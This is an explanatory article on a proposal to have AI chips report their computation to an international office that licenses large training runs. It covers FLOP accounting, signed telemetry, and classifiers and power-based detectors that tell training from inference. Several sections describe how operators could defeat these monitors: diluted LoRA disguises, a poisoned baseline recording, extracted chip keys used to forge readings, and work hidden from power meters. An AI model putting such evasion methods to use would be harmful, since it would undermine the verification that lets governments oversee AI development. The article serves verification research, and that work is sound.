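# Direct International Monitoring of AI Computation: Hardware Reports to a Multilateral Office and Compute Permissions It Can Refuse

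## The proposal in outline

Direct international monitoring of AI computation is a proposal for limiting how powerful AI systems can become. The specialised chips that train and run these systems would report how much work they do to an office of an international agency, and large groups of chips would need that office's permission to keep working. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, has set out the idea most explicitly. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, using limits on computation as one of the main tools. The essay has gone through several editions. This outline starts from the September 2024 edition because it gives the office the most power.

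### A request and its answer

Suppose a company is training a model on 20,000 AI chips in a single data center. Before starting, it registered the run and declared that it would take 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 5 followed by 25 zeros). The chips have permission for a block of 10^24 operations, about 14 hours of work at full speed. As the block runs down, the cluster sends the office a reading of the work done so far and requests another block.

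The office checks that the reading came from those chips, adds it to the earlier readings and looks up the run in the registry. If the total fits the declaration and stays under the limit governments have agreed on, the office signs a license for the next block and training continues. If the next block would take the run over the limit, the office doesn't sign. The chips then finish the work they still have permission for and halt without the office sending a stop command or inspectors, because their control software won't start anything new without a valid license.

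These numbers are illustrative. Aguirre does not specify the size of a block or how often a cluster would have to request permission, but the order of events follows the last stage of the 2024 scheme.

### Operations, chips and signatures

The office would measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The speed of a chip or group of chips is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and multiplying that speed by running time gives the amount of computation. A top consumer graphics card at the time of the 2024 edition ran at about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and would take nearly 10,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips, which together reach 10^18 FLOP/s by Aguirre's rough estimate, would take about three years, and twenty thousand would take two months.

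AI uses computation in two ways. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a neural network until it performs its task well. Inference uses the finished network to answer questions or carry out work. Training is a single enormous job, while running one copy of a large model takes far less computation, perhaps a few dozen chips, though a popular service runs a great many copies at once. The scheme therefore has two limits, one in FLOP on the total computation that goes into a model and one in FLOP/s on the speed at which it runs. Aguirre justifies the speed limit on the grounds that people cannot meaningfully oversee a system that operates dramatically faster than they do.

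"AI chips" here means the high-end processors that companies install in data centers, not the ones in phones and laptops. A cluster is a set of these chips connected by fast network links so that they work as one machine. Each chip has firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. A manufacturer could use firmware to count the chip's operations and require a license. Aguirre thinks that firmware and software updates could implement many of the requirements on existing chips, though a robust version would need new generations of hardware.

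The chips and the office sign their messages digitally. A signer holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to produce a signature for each message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that message and that signer. The check fails if even one digit of the message has changed, and knowing the public key doesn't help anyone forge a signature. Each chip signs its readings with its own private key and the office checks them, while the office signs its licenses with a private key of its own and the chip's firmware checks those. *How to not build AGI*, the hardware chapter in the 2025 edition of *Keep the Future Human*, likens the necessary features to the ones that already let a phone accept only approved system software. A signature proves where a reading came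 from but not that it is correct, so a chip with a faulty or doctored counter would still put a valid signature on a false reading.

### Why limit computation

Governments could try to limit AI through its data, its algorithms, the people who build it or the computation it uses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) finds computation the easiest of these to govern, mostly because it is physical. Anyone can copy a public dataset or algorithm at almost no cost. The paper gives the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict access to in the 1970s. By contrast, two parties can't use the same chip for different work at the same moment, and whoever holds the chip can shut others out.

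Computation is also measurable, because inspectors can count chips and each type has a known speed. Large clusters are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Training computation has tracked capability fairly well, at least for general-purpose systems, since models have tended to improve smoothly as developers used more computation to train them.

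A few companies dominate the supply of advanced AI chips. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print them. TSMC manufactures the large majority of the chips, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics processors. (These shares come from 2024 or earlier.) Aguirre thinks the plan is feasible only because of this concentration. Requiring every advanced AI chip to report its work would take the cooperation of a handful of firms, rather than of every programmer, as a rule about algorithms would.

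Finding a data center from outside, however, doesn't reveal which models it hosts, and most data centers run plenty of work unrelated to AI, as Sastry and colleagues point out. This is the best argument for having the hardware itself report. *Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 War on the Rocks essay on lessons from arms control, rates monitoring training computation as the most straightforward of the verifiable limits on AI. In its main case, which is more modest than Aguirre's, the United States and China monitor each other's large runs so that neither is caught off guard, while both continue developing AI. Aguirre's office could also stop such runs.

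The main weakness of a computation limit is that computation is an imperfect proxy for capability, as capability is for risk. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance on image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, performance that took 10^27 FLOP at the start would take only 10^26 after two and a half years, and Aguirre concedes that a limit "would not be a useful one for very long". The 2024 scheme therefore lets the agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. Narrow systems fall below the limit even without better algorithms. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Aguirre considers it a benefit that such tools would stay legal, but Sastry and colleagues say that governing computation can't catch small specialised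 models with dangerous capabilities.

### Four stages

Aguirre doesn't propose to set up the office at once. The 2024 edition builds toward it from American domestic regulation:

1. **A US pause.** The executive branch asks companies that are based in the US, do business there or use American-made chips to stop any new training run above the limit.
2. **US registration and licensing.** Within about a year, companies must register runs above 10^25 FLOP in a federal database. Any cluster capable of 10^16 FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote "custodian", a body that is or includes the chip's manufacturer. The custodian receives telemetry (readings that the hardware sends automatically) along with requests for more computation, and it grants the licenses. It also reports totals to the federal agency, which compares them with the database to find large runs that nobody registered.
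3. **An international agency.** The US, China and the other countries that can make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create a new UN agency. Custodians now report to a new office inside it as well as to their home governments. Export controls keep high-end chips from countries that stay out.
4. **Direct reporting and licensing.** The chips report to the UN office themselves, in addition to the custodian. Licenses must come from the agency, or from the agency and the custodian together. The agency settles the limits in discussion with the member states, which give them legal force at home, and it can refuse a license to any system that asks for more.

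The step from the third stage to the fourth distinguishes the proposal. At the third stage, the office reads totals that a chip maker has compiled, and it would have little to check them against if the company or the government it answers to misreported them. At the fourth stage, the office receives signed readings directly from the hardware and gains a veto. Until then, if it spotted an illegal run, it could only complain to the custodian or the government concerned.

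A veto over the world's largest computers is a great deal of power for one office, and the 2024 edition includes a way to spread it. A license could require signatures from N of M custodians. If it required three of five, for example, it would also take three custodians to block a run.

Aguirre argues for this order of stages because the US will have built the means to check compliance with a limit before the diplomats meet. The drawback is that the plan depends on the US going first, and on China then accepting a system whose first version American regulators and chip companies designed.

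### What changed in 2025

The March 2025 edition moves the plan into Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, in shorter form and with different numbers.

| | September 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Limit on running | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Runs that companies must register | above 10^25 FLOP | above 10^25 FLOP |
| Clusters that need regular permission | 10^16 FLOP/s and up | 10^18 FLOP/s and up |
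| Who gives permission at the US stage | custodian | "governor" |
| International body | new UN agency | new agency on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Direct reports from chips to that body | yes | yes |
| That body's own power to refuse | stated | not stated |

The 2025 edition raised the training limit tenfold and the speed limit ten-thousandfold. The speed limit probably had to rise so much more because the old one, 10^16 FLOP/s, covered very small machines. By the edition's own rough figures, ten H100s reach that speed, as does a single B200, Nvidia's newest chip at the time. The old limit would therefore have required international licensing for machines with fewer chips than the few dozen that one copy of a large model may need. It also fit poorly with the old training limit, since a cluster running at 10^16 FLOP/s would take more than 300 years to reach 10^26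 FLOP. The 2025 limits fit together much better, since a cluster at the new speed limit, very roughly 100,000 H100s, would reach the new training limit in about four months.

The other change, which matters more for the office, is that the 2025 appendix drops the sentences that required a license from the international agency and allowed the agency to refuse one. It also drops the statement that the agency should keep the ability to shut down advanced AI systems. The chips still report directly to the agency, and the agency still agrees limits with the member states. Permission appears only at the US stage, where a remote "governor" would grant it. According to the chapter on hardware, the governor would by default be the company that sells the chips, though other arrangements are possible and several governors could share the role. The same chapter leaves it to the countries that host AI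 systems to impose the limits.

Read literally, the 2025 edition has the office monitor computation and leaves enforcement to someone else. The wording is weak evidence, though, because the appendix is condensed (it still mentions "the custodian" without saying who that is) and nothing in it prevents the member states from naming the agency as a governor. Still, only the 2024 edition explicitly gives an international office its own veto, which readers of the later edition would have to infer.

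### December 2026

No international agency receives telemetry from AI chips or licenses their use. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (July 2026) complained that no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine an AI laboratory's work, or any arrangement for evaluating training runs. American regulation has also moved away from the second stage. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a weaker form of Aguirre's registry, but the government had rescinded the order by the time the 2025 edition appeared.

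The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published in September, is the closest thing to diplomatic movement so far. Its 22 signatories, mostly heads of state and government, asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. The call mentions neither computation limits nor licenses. It is not binding and leaves the thresholds undefined, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* noted. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. Aguirre's third stage can't begin without the US and China.

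That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) responded to the week's speeches by demanding measures that each country could take within its own borders: licensing AI companies, holding them and their executives liable, halting the most dangerous lines of development, and barring firms that don't comply from the market. The statement does not mention an international office for computation.

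## Counting computation from hardware readings

To enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the office would have to calculate the number of operations from the readings of many thousands of chips, then decide which model those operations belong to. The calculation is fairly easy if nobody has falsified the readings. Attributing the operations to a model is much harder, and chip readings don't help with some parts of it.

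### What a chip records

AI chips already measure much of their own activity, mostly because data-center operators want to find faults and idle machines. Nvidia's main tool for collecting these measurements is Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which takes a reading every second by default. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI work.) *Profiling*, the part of Nvidia's manual on activity counters, defines most of these counters as averages over an interval, so they don't provide a log of what ran.

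| Reading | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Cycles per second | Whether the chip did any work in those cycles |
| GPU utilization | Share of time in which some program was running | How much of the chip the program used |
| Multiprocessor activity | Share of time in which the chip's processing blocks had work loaded | Whether they were calculating or waiting for data |
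| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the matrix-multiplying units were busy | Which program was using them, and for what |
| Memory traffic | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from the chip's memory | What the data was |
| Link traffic | Bytes per second to other chips and the host computer | Whether the bytes were training updates, answers to users or something else |
| Power | Energy drawn | How many operations the energy paid for |

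Tensor activity is a much better measure of computation than GPU utilization, which can stay high while chips are only synchronising with one another, according to the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*. Tensor cores are the units that multiply matrices, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which matrix multiplication made up over 90 percent of the floating-point operations in large language models.

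An A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, can do about 220,000 16-bit operations per clock cycle with its tensor cores fully busy. Multiplying that figure by the number of cycles and by the tensor activity gives a count of operations. In a test run in Nvidia's manual, tensor activity held at about 93 percent and the chip performed about 253 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Based on the chip's published peak of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s, 93 percent activity would give 290 × 10^12, about 15 percent more than the chip actually did. The clock may have been running below its top speed, in which case the office would need the clock reading too.

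Nvidia's developer tools can read finer counters, but a monitoring method built on one of them slows jobs too much for permanent use. It adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to a job's running time, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026).

The existing counters also weren't meant for use against an adversary. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the H100's counters as debugging aids and says a purpose-built operation meter is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Monfared and colleagues point out that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the readings. They try to avoid relying on the counters by sending the chip timed puzzles, which it solves more slowly if it is running other work. This roughly shows how busy the chip is, but not what it is doing, and the puzzles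 also take time and power.

### From readings to a total

If the readings are authentic, the estimate is a multiplication:

computation = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40 percent of peak, which is plausible for a large training run, 100,000 such chips together perform about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 289 days.

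The office could get the number of chips from an inventory and their peak speed from the manufacturer's data sheets. The uncertain factor is the share of peak speed the chips reach. The run would take 386 days at 30 percent of peak speed, 231 days at 50 percent, and 116 days at full peak speed. The office would know this 116-day minimum without any activity readings.

Number format can change the count more than any of this. Chips do arithmetic faster when they use fewer digits. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the A100's peak speeds as 19.5 × 10^12 operations per second in standard 32-bit arithmetic, 312 × 10^12 in 16-bit and 624 × 10^12 in 8-bit integers. If the example cluster switched to an 8-bit format with twice the peak speed and still achieved 40 percent of peak, it would reach 10^27 operations in about 145 days.

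Newer Nvidia chips have separate tensor counters for different formats, so the office could apply the right peak speed to each. It would still have to decide what to count, because an 8-bit operation is less precise than a 16-bit one and an integer operation isn't a floating-point operation. The rescinded American reporting rule covered "integer or floating-point operations". Aguirre's definitions allow "FLOP or other units" and don't name a format, so a treaty would have to specify one.

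Idle time matters less, but it is easy to count twice. Suppose the example cluster achieves 40 percent of peak while running and is down a tenth of the time. The run then takes about 321 days. If the office averages tensor activity over the whole period, the average already includes the downtime, and subtracting another tenth would make the count too low.

Chips also repeat work. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much computation. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from three units of work to four, so the hardware would report about a third more operations than the developer's formula gives, even if nobody cheated. Redoing work lost in a crash adds to the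 difference. An agreement would have to specify whether it limits the operations that the chips execute or the ones that the algorithm strictly requires.

When a cluster contains more than one type of chip, the office has to calculate the computation separately for each type. If half of the 100,000 chips were A100s, the cluster would perform about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and need about 441 days. An office that assumed all the chips were the faster type would overestimate the total by half.

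Power use offers an independent check, since an inspector can meter the supply cable without relying on the operator's software, but it is a weak check on the number of operations. In tests on an A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that one operation used anywhere from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on number format. Two workloads that use the same amount of electricity could therefore perform very different numbers of operations.

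They then calculated how much undeclared work an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. The upper bound was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format, and it can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. This bound assumes the operator has every advantage at once, but a schedule the researchers constructed still hid at least 0.41 of capacity. If the upper bound carried over to the example cluster, a secret run could be about as fast as the declared one. Giving the inspector far more than a meter, including the power to rerun the declared work, lowered the bound to 0.059 in the most restricted case. At that rate, a hidden run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than five years, which would probably be good enough.

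### Which model the operations belong to

Hardware readings give the computation done by a set of chips, but Aguirre's training limit applies to a model, which may have been developed across several clusters, companies and years. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* counts a model's computation with a "compute causal graph". The graph starts from something the model produced, such as an answer to a question, and includes every digital computation whose result, had it been different, could have changed that output. This covers producing the output, training the model and preparing its data. If another AI system generated some of the data, the computation behind that system also counts. The count continues backward until it reaches a point where a human made a significant change to the input. If it is unclear whether a computation had an effect, the office should assume that it did.

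The model's Training Compute is the total for the finished network. For a model trained from scratch on human-written data, this is the usual figure for the training run. Hardware readings can supply that figure reasonably well, but other cases are harder.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller set of data. Aguirre's rule adds the computation used for fine-tuning to all the computation that went into the original model. Suppose one company uses 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model and another uses 8 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. The total is 1.03 × 10^27, just over the 2025 limit. But the fine-tuning takes the example cluster 23 days, and its readings look like those of any other 23-day job, because no counter records where the starting weights (the numbers that make up the model) came from.

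The gap between the hardware readings and the total that the rule counts is much wider with distillation. A developer distills a model by training a smaller "student" on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the rule counts the training computation of both toward the student's total. A student that took 10^24 FLOP, about seven hours on the example cluster, would be over the limit if its teacher's training had used exactly the limit. The teacher might have run in another country a year earlier, leaving only a text file of its outputs.

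The same principle applies to synthetic data, meaning data that an AI system generates for training, but it is hard to know where to stop counting. Text collected from the web today includes a lot of AI output, and on a literal reading a new model trained on it would have to count the training computation of every model that produced some of that text. The human cutoff is presumably meant to prevent this, but Aguirre doesn't say how much editing makes a change "significant", and chip readings can't show whether a person rewrote a document or did almost nothing to it.

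If a developer trains several models and discards most of them "on the basis of human judgment", the computation used on the rejects doesn't count toward the model it keeps. Ten runs of 10^26 FLOP can give the office the same total as a single run of 10^27, but the model kept from the ten counts as only 10^26. If a program made the choice instead, the exemption as written wouldn't apply, and the rejects would probably count because their results helped determine which model was kept. The exemption looks easy to exploit, because a company could have an employee approve whatever the program chose.

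The speed limit has a similar problem. Aguirre defines the Inference Compute Rate as the computation that goes into a model's next output, divided by the time between outputs, and says that for steady use it is roughly the speed of the whole cluster. That approximation works when one system uses all the chips, but in a service with thousands of copies, the work on one customer's answer has no effect on another's. For a copy running on 32 of the example's chips at 40 percent of peak, the definition gives about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, while the approximation gives the whole cluster's peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, exactly the 2025 limit.

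The office could avoid some of these disputes by counting everything a cluster does toward the run that its owner declared. This would tend to overcount, which would penalise companies that share clusters between projects, and it would still miss the earlier computation behind a fine-tuned or distilled model. The office would need other evidence to count that, such as declarations and company workload logs.

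### Telling training from inference

Aguirre sets separate limits for training and running AI models, so the office would also want to know which one a chip is doing. In April 2026 Ansari rated software that makes this distinction ready for use with cooperative operators, but found no systematic tests against operators who disguise their work. Several groups have since run such tests.

Rahman and Tajdari built a statistical classifier to identify training from nine built-in chip readings, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second. The readings came from 1,404 runs of 162 different jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, but it flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. At that rate, if a site with 100,000 chips ran only inference, about 3,000 of them would look like training at any moment. An office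 would have to look for patterns across many chips before it accused anyone.

Over five rounds, the researchers then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them. The classifier usually did well against disguises it had not yet been trained on, and it caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips. It did worst, at 43 percent, against a disguise that mixed a little fine-tuning into a lot of inference. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. The designer of this disguise had also seen the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier.

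Rahman and Tajdari argue that the defender has a lasting advantage, because the backward pass means training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. An operator can spread out the extra work but can't skip it. This argument works well for very large runs, where diluting the training would make it impractically slow, but less well for modest fine-tuning.

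All of these results assume that the counter readings have not been falsified. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that assumption by clamping a current probe around the power cable of a single H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a dip in current when the program updated the weights. Memory speed limits that step, so the chip's arithmetic units are less active.

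The researchers tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The classifier caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time, though it had not been trained on them. It caught the fourth, diluted LoRA, only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then added a rule that checks for the dip, which raised detection to at least 98 percent.

A classifier of this sort needs examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tests a method that records what the permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. On 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false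 alarms an hour, though a rate estimated from one alarm is very uncertain. The model used in the test was tiny, with 168 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

Flaws in the recording of permitted work are more worrying. When the recording left out one kind of permitted work, the monitor gave constant false alarms, which the inspector would at least notice. But a little training in the recording made the monitor miss hidden training with no sign of a fault. Adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold cut detection of one hidden run to zero. The operator has every reason to try this, since the inspector makes the recording on the operator's own chips.

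Metering a whole building would be easier than putting a probe on every chip. The size of the load alone isn't enough to identify an AI site, because a site with 10,000 H100-class chips blends in with other large electricity users, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). The rhythm of the power draw is more promising, because the chips in a large training run all calculate and then all exchange results, about once a second, which makes their power draw rise and fall in step.

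*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step wildly. This hid up to 73 percent of five-minute stretches, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale trials, models disguised this way also needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to learn as much. However, the power traces were simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

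Even a perfect classifier wouldn't settle how to count computation. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks and the developer updates it according to the results. Much of the computation is practice, which is physically inference, but all of it counts toward Training Compute because it falls inside the causal graph.

None of these experiments measured a real run on thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari went up to eight, and the two current-probe studies used one. A proposal for an open observatory of computation would start to fill this gap by having publicly funded clusters publish their chip readings with labels stating what was running. Researchers would use the archive to test classifiers and eventually to agree on a measurement standard, as the International Bureau of Weights and Measures does for units. Switzerland's Alps machine is the suggested starting point because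 it has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and developers used it to train Apertus, a fully open model. The archive wouldn't catch operators who cheat, because nobody is worried about the ones who would volunteer. But it could show whether results from one chip hold at a realistic scale, and frontier companies are unlikely to provide such labelled data.

### Monitoring software that chip makers offer

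Tools for collecting readings from large fleets are already in commercial use. *DCGM Metrics*, from the documentation for the cluster-management toolkit Omnia, lists AMD's ROCm SMI library as the counterpart to Nvidia's DCGM. Nvidia has also set up a central service, Fleet Intelligence, which it first announced in December 2025 (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*, 2025) and made generally available in May 2026.

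Nvidia offers its Fleet Intelligence service free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-center chips. Customers who opt in install a small open-source program on each machine to stream readings to Nvidia's cloud. At launch the service covered the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Version 1.4 added the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. The service can also check that a chip's firmware is genuine, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

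According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the program sends each chip's model and serial number and the machine's public and private IP addresses. It also sends regular readings of clock speeds, slowdowns from heat or power limits, memory use and memory errors. Later versions can produce an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature and give other software access to all the data through an interface. An international office could use much of this unchanged. It would also face ordinary faults, such as one, fixed in version 1.3, that gave several GB200 chips the same serial number in the inventory.

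Nvidia therefore already receives telemetry from customers who sign up, much as Aguirre's custodian would, but it cannot control what they run. In its first announcement, Nvidia said that the service was optional and read-only, that it could not change a chip's settings or operation, and that Nvidia's chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. A company that does not want to report its computation can choose not to install the program.

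## Sending readings to the office securely and confidentially

The office can use a reading only if it knows which chip sent it and when, and that nobody changed it on the way. Digital signatures and a few related tools can establish most of this. But they don't show whether the chip's counter counts correctly, or determine who else can see the reading.

### One reading, from chip to office

In an hour at 40 percent of peak speed, one H100 in the example cluster of 100,000 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations. Its firmware calculates this figure from the chip's counters and puts it in a short message with the chip's identity, a sequence number that goes up by one with each message, and a random number that the office sent out for that hour. The chip signs the message with its private key and sends one copy to the custodian and one to the office. Aguirre doesn't specify a message format,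 so these details are illustrative. With hourly reports, this cluster alone would send the office 2.4 million messages a day.

| Step | What it establishes | What the office has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counter measures the work | How much the chip did | The counter's design and the firmware that reads it |
| Firmware adds identity, sequence number and random number | Which chip, in what order, and that the message is new | That nobody can reset the sequence number |
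| Chip signs the message | That nobody altered it afterward | That the private key has never left the chip |
| Chip sends two copies | That one receiver can't lose a reading unnoticed | That the operator doesn't block both routes |
| Office checks the signature and firmware | That an approved chip running approved firmware sent it | The maker's factory records and the list of approved firmware |

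The random number stops an operator from recording messages during a quiet week and resending them during a secret training run, because the old messages can't contain the current hour's number. The sequence number lets the office detect gaps: if message 513 arrives right after 511, the office is missing the report on an hour of that chip's work. To keep operators from lowering the count, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests recording it by burning tiny fuses on the chip, which can't be reversed.

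To check a signature, the office needs to know that the public key belongs to a real chip and not to a program on the operator's laptop. The manufacturer vouches for this by installing a private key in each chip at the factory and signing a certificate for the matching public key. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the same chain for general-purpose processors and notes that the evidence is only as strong as one's trust in the vendor's systems.

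The message can also include a fingerprint of the firmware, which the office compares with the approved version. Engineers call a chip's signed statement about itself an attestation. Secure boot supports attestation by preventing the chip from starting with unapproved firmware. But the firmware takes its own fingerprint, so a malicious version might report the approved version's fingerprint instead. Baker and colleagues think inspectors may have to take apart a random sample of chips and scan the memory that holds the first code to load.

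A chip that reports the correct firmware fingerprint at noon could be running different firmware by 12:30. Proposed safeguards include a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware, and queries sent at random times that the chip must answer before anyone could restore the approved firmware.

The chip maker has the most power in this arrangement. It designs the counter, installs the keys and normally approves the firmware. If it kept copies of the private keys, it could forge readings from any chip it had sold. Under an agreement between the United States and China, China would have to rely on Nvidia and the United States on Huawei. It may be possible to transfer the authority to approve firmware from the maker to the inspecting body, but someone would still have to check the chip's design for hidden functions.

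According to MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 digest of an earlier paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the security features on current chips aren't meant to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the private key. An operator with the key could run the chip on any firmware and have another computer sign invented readings.

Ansari considers Nvidia's confidential computing on the H100 the most relevant existing feature. It runs programs in a sealed area of the AI chip where even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change them, but Ansari thinks it needs further research before governments could rely on it. Similar features on ordinary processors have a discouraging record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and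 replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Two receivers and one meter

In the last stage of Aguirre's 2024 scheme, the chips report to the office as well as to the custodian. The second copy helps mainly when messages go missing, since the signature already protects against tampering. If every reading went through the custodian and reading 512 never reached the office, the operator could blame the custodian and the custodian could blame the network. With direct reporting, the office has its own copy. If the office accuses a government of exceeding the limit, the government can use the custodian's copy to check whether the office left anything out.

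Both copies, however, come from the same counter and rely on the same firmware and key. If someone has doctored the counter to show half the real work, both receivers get the same wrong figure and their records match. A match is therefore good evidence that the messages arrived intact, but no evidence that the meter works. Worse, the custodian may be the company that designed the meter. An independent check needs a different measurement, preferably from another company's device.

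### Sensors outside the chip

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the think tank RAND, propose six layers of verification, each of which could, in its full form, check compliance by itself. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips. Network taps copy data passing between chips, and analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power. The other three depend on people and consist of whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

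The layers also reinforce one another, because defeating a chip's security takes engineers, who might reveal the attempt. A large AI project can involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 with work on GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. This protection could weaken as AI does more of the engineering.

On-chip features provide the most complete information, because the chip can log the code and data it is using. External devices have to infer this, but inspectors can attach them to existing chips, and designers can build them for security instead of speed.

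The volume of data makes tapping difficult. Chips within a server exchange terabytes per second over proprietary links, and tapping those would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the machine. Connections between servers carry closer to 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to tap, but they reveal less of the computation. A tap on these connections that kept everything would still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to take random samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to tell from such samples whether a cluster ran only the program its owner declared.

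Analog sensors could support a cruder check that Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Power meters show how long the chips were running, and the inspector compares this with how long the declared work should have taken. The example cluster runs for 2.4 million chip-hours a day at 40 percent of peak speed. If the inspector believes a well-run cluster reaches 50 percent, the declared work should have taken only about 1.9 million chip-hours. The operator then has to explain the remaining fifth of the chip-hours. The operator may be hiding another job, or its engineers may run the cluster less efficiently than the inspector assumed.

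Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, although this would give them technical know-how. They think outside devices are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error.

A tap can also sit at the edge of the data center. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway through which all traffic into and out of a cluster must pass. The gateway computes hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change and that practically nobody can use to recover the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. If the inspector challenges a hash, the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and checks it. If one record in a thousand is false,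 3,200 random challenges have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

The design avoids any processor that both sides have to trust. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that only correct hashes are leaving. The gateway also evens out the timing of packets and rewrites some of their header fields, because a cheat could use either to smuggle out a message. It is meant to keep the results of a secret run from leaving over the monitored cables, though it doesn't stop the run itself, and inspectors would have to make sure there were no other cables. The gateway would give the office a useful second source on what a cluster had been doing, but the office would still need a meter because the gateway doesn't count operations.

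### How soon it could work

Baker and colleagues say the layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but determined states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* that outside devices might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy, while new on-chip mechanisms would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips. They rate rules on data-center computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

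Other experts' estimates for hardware-based verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

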